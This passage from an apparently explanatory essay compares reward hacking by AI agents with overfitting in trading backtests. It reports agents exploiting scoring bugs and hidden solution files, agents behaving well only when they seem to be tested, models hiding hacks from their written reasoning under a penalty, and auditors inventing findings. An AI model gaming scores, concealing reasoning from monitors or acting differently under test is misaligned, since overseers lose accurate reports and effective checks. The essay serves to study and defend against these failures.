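The second agent escapes detection because the same faulty program scores both the training and test sets. If a developer generates environments with one program and splits them at random, both sets contain the same errors, much as a faulty trading simulator inflates profit on new data too.

Held-out environments with different errors are not enough either, because an agent may ignore one kind of loophole and exploit another. In Roth and colleagues' text games, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden solution file but exploited a bug in the game's code in 40% of runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10% of runs and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%.

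The third agent has learned to behave well in situations that look like tests. It need not intend to deceive anyone, since training may have given it different habits for artificial and ordinary situations. The signs of a test can be obvious. Rosu and Wang (2026) report in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that the language models developers use to probe other models for bad behavior often produce unrealistic investigations. Adding more held-out environments does not help if the agent can recognize all of them as tests.

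### Finding the errors before the agent does

Held-out environments and statistical corrections don't remove shared errors, so someone has to search the simulator for them. In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) did this for a simulated online clothing store. The agent sets prices, orders stock, ships goods and handles returns for 30 to 365 simulated days, while a hidden model generates demand. Growth in the store's net assets determines 70% of the score, reliable service 20% and attendance 10%.

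They audited 756 trial runs and searched the code for exploits. Whenever they found one, they changed the store's rules and wrote a regression test, which fails if a later change to the code lets the exploit work again. They also added it to a scripted "exploiter" that tries every known exploit. Four examples show how ordinary the errors were:

| Exploit | Why it paid | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quit early | Attendance counted only the periods the agent had played, so leaving after 5 of 60 earned full marks | Count all 60 |
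| Leave orders unshipped at the end | The program canceled open orders without fines | Enforce every obligation that falls due |
| Refund 80% of the price | The agent received full credit for handling the return | Scale the credit with the refund |
| List a cheap size that is out of stock | Demand depended on the median price of all sizes | Use only sizes in stock |

Suppose a shirt comes in three sizes and only one is in stock. An agent could list the two missing sizes at $10 and the available one at $40. The median price would be $10, so the shirt would attract the demand of a $10 shirt but sell for $40.

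After the repairs, the exploiter averaged 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for three scripted strategies that use no exploits. The weakest of the three ships every order and makes no other decisions. A policy that attends every period but takes no action scored 0.10, so using the known exploits had become worse than doing nothing.

The exploiter only tries exploits that its designers have already closed, so its low score is no evidence about the ones they missed. As a further check, Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing, which keeps small changes that raise the score, on one task. Neither method scored above 0.40, and the pass mark was 0.72. They also trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B for 1,080 episodes on five short tasks. Its average score on 11 held-out tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, mainly because the model shipped more orders on time and handled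 more returns. A real shop would want these improvements, though a longer run might still find an exploit.

The held-out tasks shared the catalog, demand model and random seeds of the training tasks, so an error common to both would have raised both scores.

The experiment also shows that a gap between training and held-out scores can appear without exploitation. The score on training tasks rose from 0.22 in the first four steps to 0.61 in the last ten, and the gap grew from about 0.08 to 0.24. But the held-out tasks lasted at least twice as long as the training tasks, and the agent often ran out of turns before they ended. A developer who wants to measure exploitation has to match the two sets for difficulty.

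Trading developers already do parts of this, such as checking fill decisions with the artificial price bars described earlier. After every change to the simulator, a trading version of the exploiter could try free round trips, impossible fills and trading on tomorrow's prices, and the change would fail the test if any of them made money. Repairs are harder in trading because the simulator has to match a real market, whereas the designers of an invented shop can choose its rules. A rule that blocks an exploit may also block a strategy that works in the real market.

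The search can also uncover errors that penalize honest agents. In StoreBench, the default full refund was sometimes rounded up by a fraction of a cent, and the payment system rejected it but accepted smaller refunds. Training in that store would have taught agents to refund customers less than they were owed.

### Counting trials and fixing the rules

Choosing the best of many trials inflates an agent's score just as it inflates a backtest result. *What survives honest evaluation?* makes this argument about any agent that searches for solutions and reports its own best result. For a language-model agent, the trials include the prompts the developer compared, as well as the training runs and checkpoints counted earlier.

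Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 100 environments each, and every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 59%. With 10,000 environments each, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the highest measured rate will be about 51%. Agent developers can often generate more environments, while a trading developer has to wait for more market history.

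This advantage is smaller when the environments are similar. By the earlier formula for correlated accounts, if the results of any two environments have a correlation of only 0.01, then 10,000 environments are about as informative as 99 independent ones.

Recording trials is easy if every run has to start through one program, which is how Gençay kept the trading ledger complete. The record matters most when results are noisy. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report two checkpoints from late in their training run, two steps apart, which averaged 0.341 and 0.373 across the held-out tasks. On one of those tasks, though, the score rose from 0.353 to 0.574. Reporting only that task and the later checkpoint would have made the training look far more successful.

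A developer can remove some of these choices by naming the checkpoint, the tasks and the pass mark before seeing any results, but is then stuck with the rule if it was badly chosen. Raghuvanshi and colleagues required that good judgment beat mass shipping in every StoreBench task. When one proposed task failed this rule, they changed the task rather than the rule.

Their comparison with human experts had no such rule, and its result depends on which attempts are counted. Eleven people scored 0.708 on average, slightly above the best model's 0.700. But in three of the 33 combinations of task and seed, a later attempt had replaced an earlier one. Two of the replacements were coached retries, and the third followed a technical fault. If the earliest completed attempts are counted instead, the human average is 0.656, below the two best models. Neither average is clearly the right one, since the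 fault was not the participant's. A rule about retries would have determined which attempts to count before anyone knew which result it favored.

### Tests that open once, or many times

The strictest holdout is a set of environments that a developer uses only once, to test one finished agent. In the options-trading example, a strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from above 3 in validation to 0.26 on this kind of test. This is evidence that such a test can overturn a good validation result, but it does not show how often that happens with AI agents.

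A sealed test is expensive because each new agent needs a new one. Running about 750 episodes of StoreBench cost roughly $16,000 in model fees, not counting the work of building it. Raghuvanshi and colleagues withhold the simulator and the evaluation tasks so that nobody can train on them, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from searching them for exploits.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to consult the same held-out data many times. The developer never sees the data. For each question, such as an agent's average score, a program calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data:

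1. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training answer.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out data.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. With a threshold of 4 points, if an agent scores 80% in training and 79% on the held-out data, the program returns 80%. If the agent scores 80% and 62%, the program returns a number close to 62%. The developer learns little about individual held-out examples from either answer, so tuning an agent to them is hard. The amount of held-out data required grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number of disagreements the budget allows.

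Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on random data with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, none of which had any relation to the label. They kept features that seemed to predict the label in both sets. With 500 such features, an ordinary holdout gave an accuracy of about 63%, when the true accuracy was 50%. The reusable holdout gave about 50%.

The mathematical guarantee requires independent examples drawn from the same source. Daily returns meet this requirement poorly, and there are too few of them. A Sharpe ratio from one year of data is so noisy that a suitable threshold would hide most of the differences a developer cares about. Agent training is a better fit if the environments are numerous and varied. But the method controls only overfitting to the held-out examples. If the training and held-out sets contain the same scoring error,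 their scores agree and the method returns the inflated score.

### Independent scoring and small releases

A second scoring program can catch errors in the first. For a trading agent, it would recalculate profit from the list of trades. For a coding agent, it could run the finished program on new inputs, in an environment the agent cannot access. This requires writing and maintaining two scoring programs, and they have to differ in more than their code. If both teams work from a specification that omits market impact, both programs will omit it too.

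The evidence for this method is fairly direct. In the tests of agents that built their own backtests, a language-model judge would have accepted 17 sessions that failed the checks of at least one program. In Roth and colleagues' text games, the separate code showed that a model that had used a loophole once almost always used it again in later games if it had memory of the earlier ones, so an early detection is a strong warning of further use.

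A staged release gives an agent to a few users, or gives it limited permissions, before wider use. This is like trading with a small account after a paper-trading test. Real use can reveal both a shared scoring error and an agent that behaves well only in tests. However, a staged release delays wider use and requires monitoring, and the agent may harm its first users.

The best evidence for out-of-sample testing comes from finance, where the same trading methods gave different results in backtests, paper trading and real-money trading. A limited release can still miss rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in one session out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 sessions. Small stakes also hide failures that depend on scale, just as trading with a $10,000 account doesn't show how larger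 trades would move prices. A good record from an agent that couldn't move money doesn't justify giving it a large budget, because the agent had no chance to misuse money.

### When a check becomes part of the reward

Once developers find a reliable check, they may want to add it to the reward. Training can then improve the score on that check either by reducing the behavior it is meant to detect or by making that behavior harder to detect, and developers can no longer tell from a better score which has happened.

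Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accident of this kind. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

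If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model discussed hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the runs were small. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

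A check can still fail when it is kept out of the reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. The models learned to hack while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. Writing reasoning that looked like the original model's may have been the easiest way to satisfy the penalty, even though the penalty did not single out talk of hacking.

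Checks can also produce false alarms when they are used as rewards. Rosu and Wang trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a behavior they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and the training included harmless models. On held-out tests, the trained auditor's quality score was 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and it rarely flagged harmless models. So a check can be a useful reward if a different check stays outside training. A trading developer could train an agent with one model of market impact and reserve another, built on different assumptions, for the final test. The reserved model becomes part of the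 training if the developer keeps adjusting the agent until it passes that test.

### Whether varied simulators help

Domain randomization, the method used in the balancing-machine experiment described earlier, trains an agent in many versions of a simulator instead of one. An exploit that depends on a particular setting fails in some of those versions, so it earns less on average.

Variation can also reward a more flexible kind of exploitation. Suppose a scoring flaw exists in half of the training environments, and three behaviors earn these rewards:

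| Behavior | Flaw present | Flaw absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always tries the exploit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Looks for the flaw, otherwise works honestly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Without variation, always trying the exploit would earn twice as much as honest work. With variation, it would no longer earn more, but an agent that looks for the flaw first still earns 50% more than the honest one.

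*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such traits spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if training makes each behavior more common in proportion to its reward,

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

If an agent looks for the flaw in 10% of attempts and is honest in the rest, the covariance is 0.0225 and the average reward is 0.525. The share of attempts in which it looks for the flaw therefore rises by about 4 points, to 14%, after one round. Real training does not follow this simple rule exactly, but in the paper's small exact model, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

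Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which the model tries to work out what the scoring program rewards and then does that.

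If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over ten environments, a skill useful in only one of them gets 1,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from an earlier toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning was very rare before training, enough variety could make it dominant afterwards.

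The argument also applies to honest general skills, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work, which raise scores in most environments. Varied environments favor reward seeking over these skills only if an agent scores higher by guessing what the scorer rewards than by doing the task, which depends on how many scoring errors remain. Repairing exploits and varying environments therefore work better together, because repairs reduce what an agent can gain by searching for flaws.

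Evidence that training makes models seek reward is mixed. Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader and another authority, such as the users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a student writing as vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, and neither experiment varied the number of environments, so the two results do not test the prediction about variety.

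The risk is simpler for a numerical trading policy. A network that receives only prices and its own holdings has no concept of a grader, but it may be able to infer from its recent fills whether the current simulator is lenient. It could then place unrealistic orders only in lenient versions and trade sensibly in strict ones. Such a policy might do well in a real market, where it would detect strict fills, but its average simulated profit would overstate its real profit. Its profit in the strictest realistic version alone would be a better estimate.
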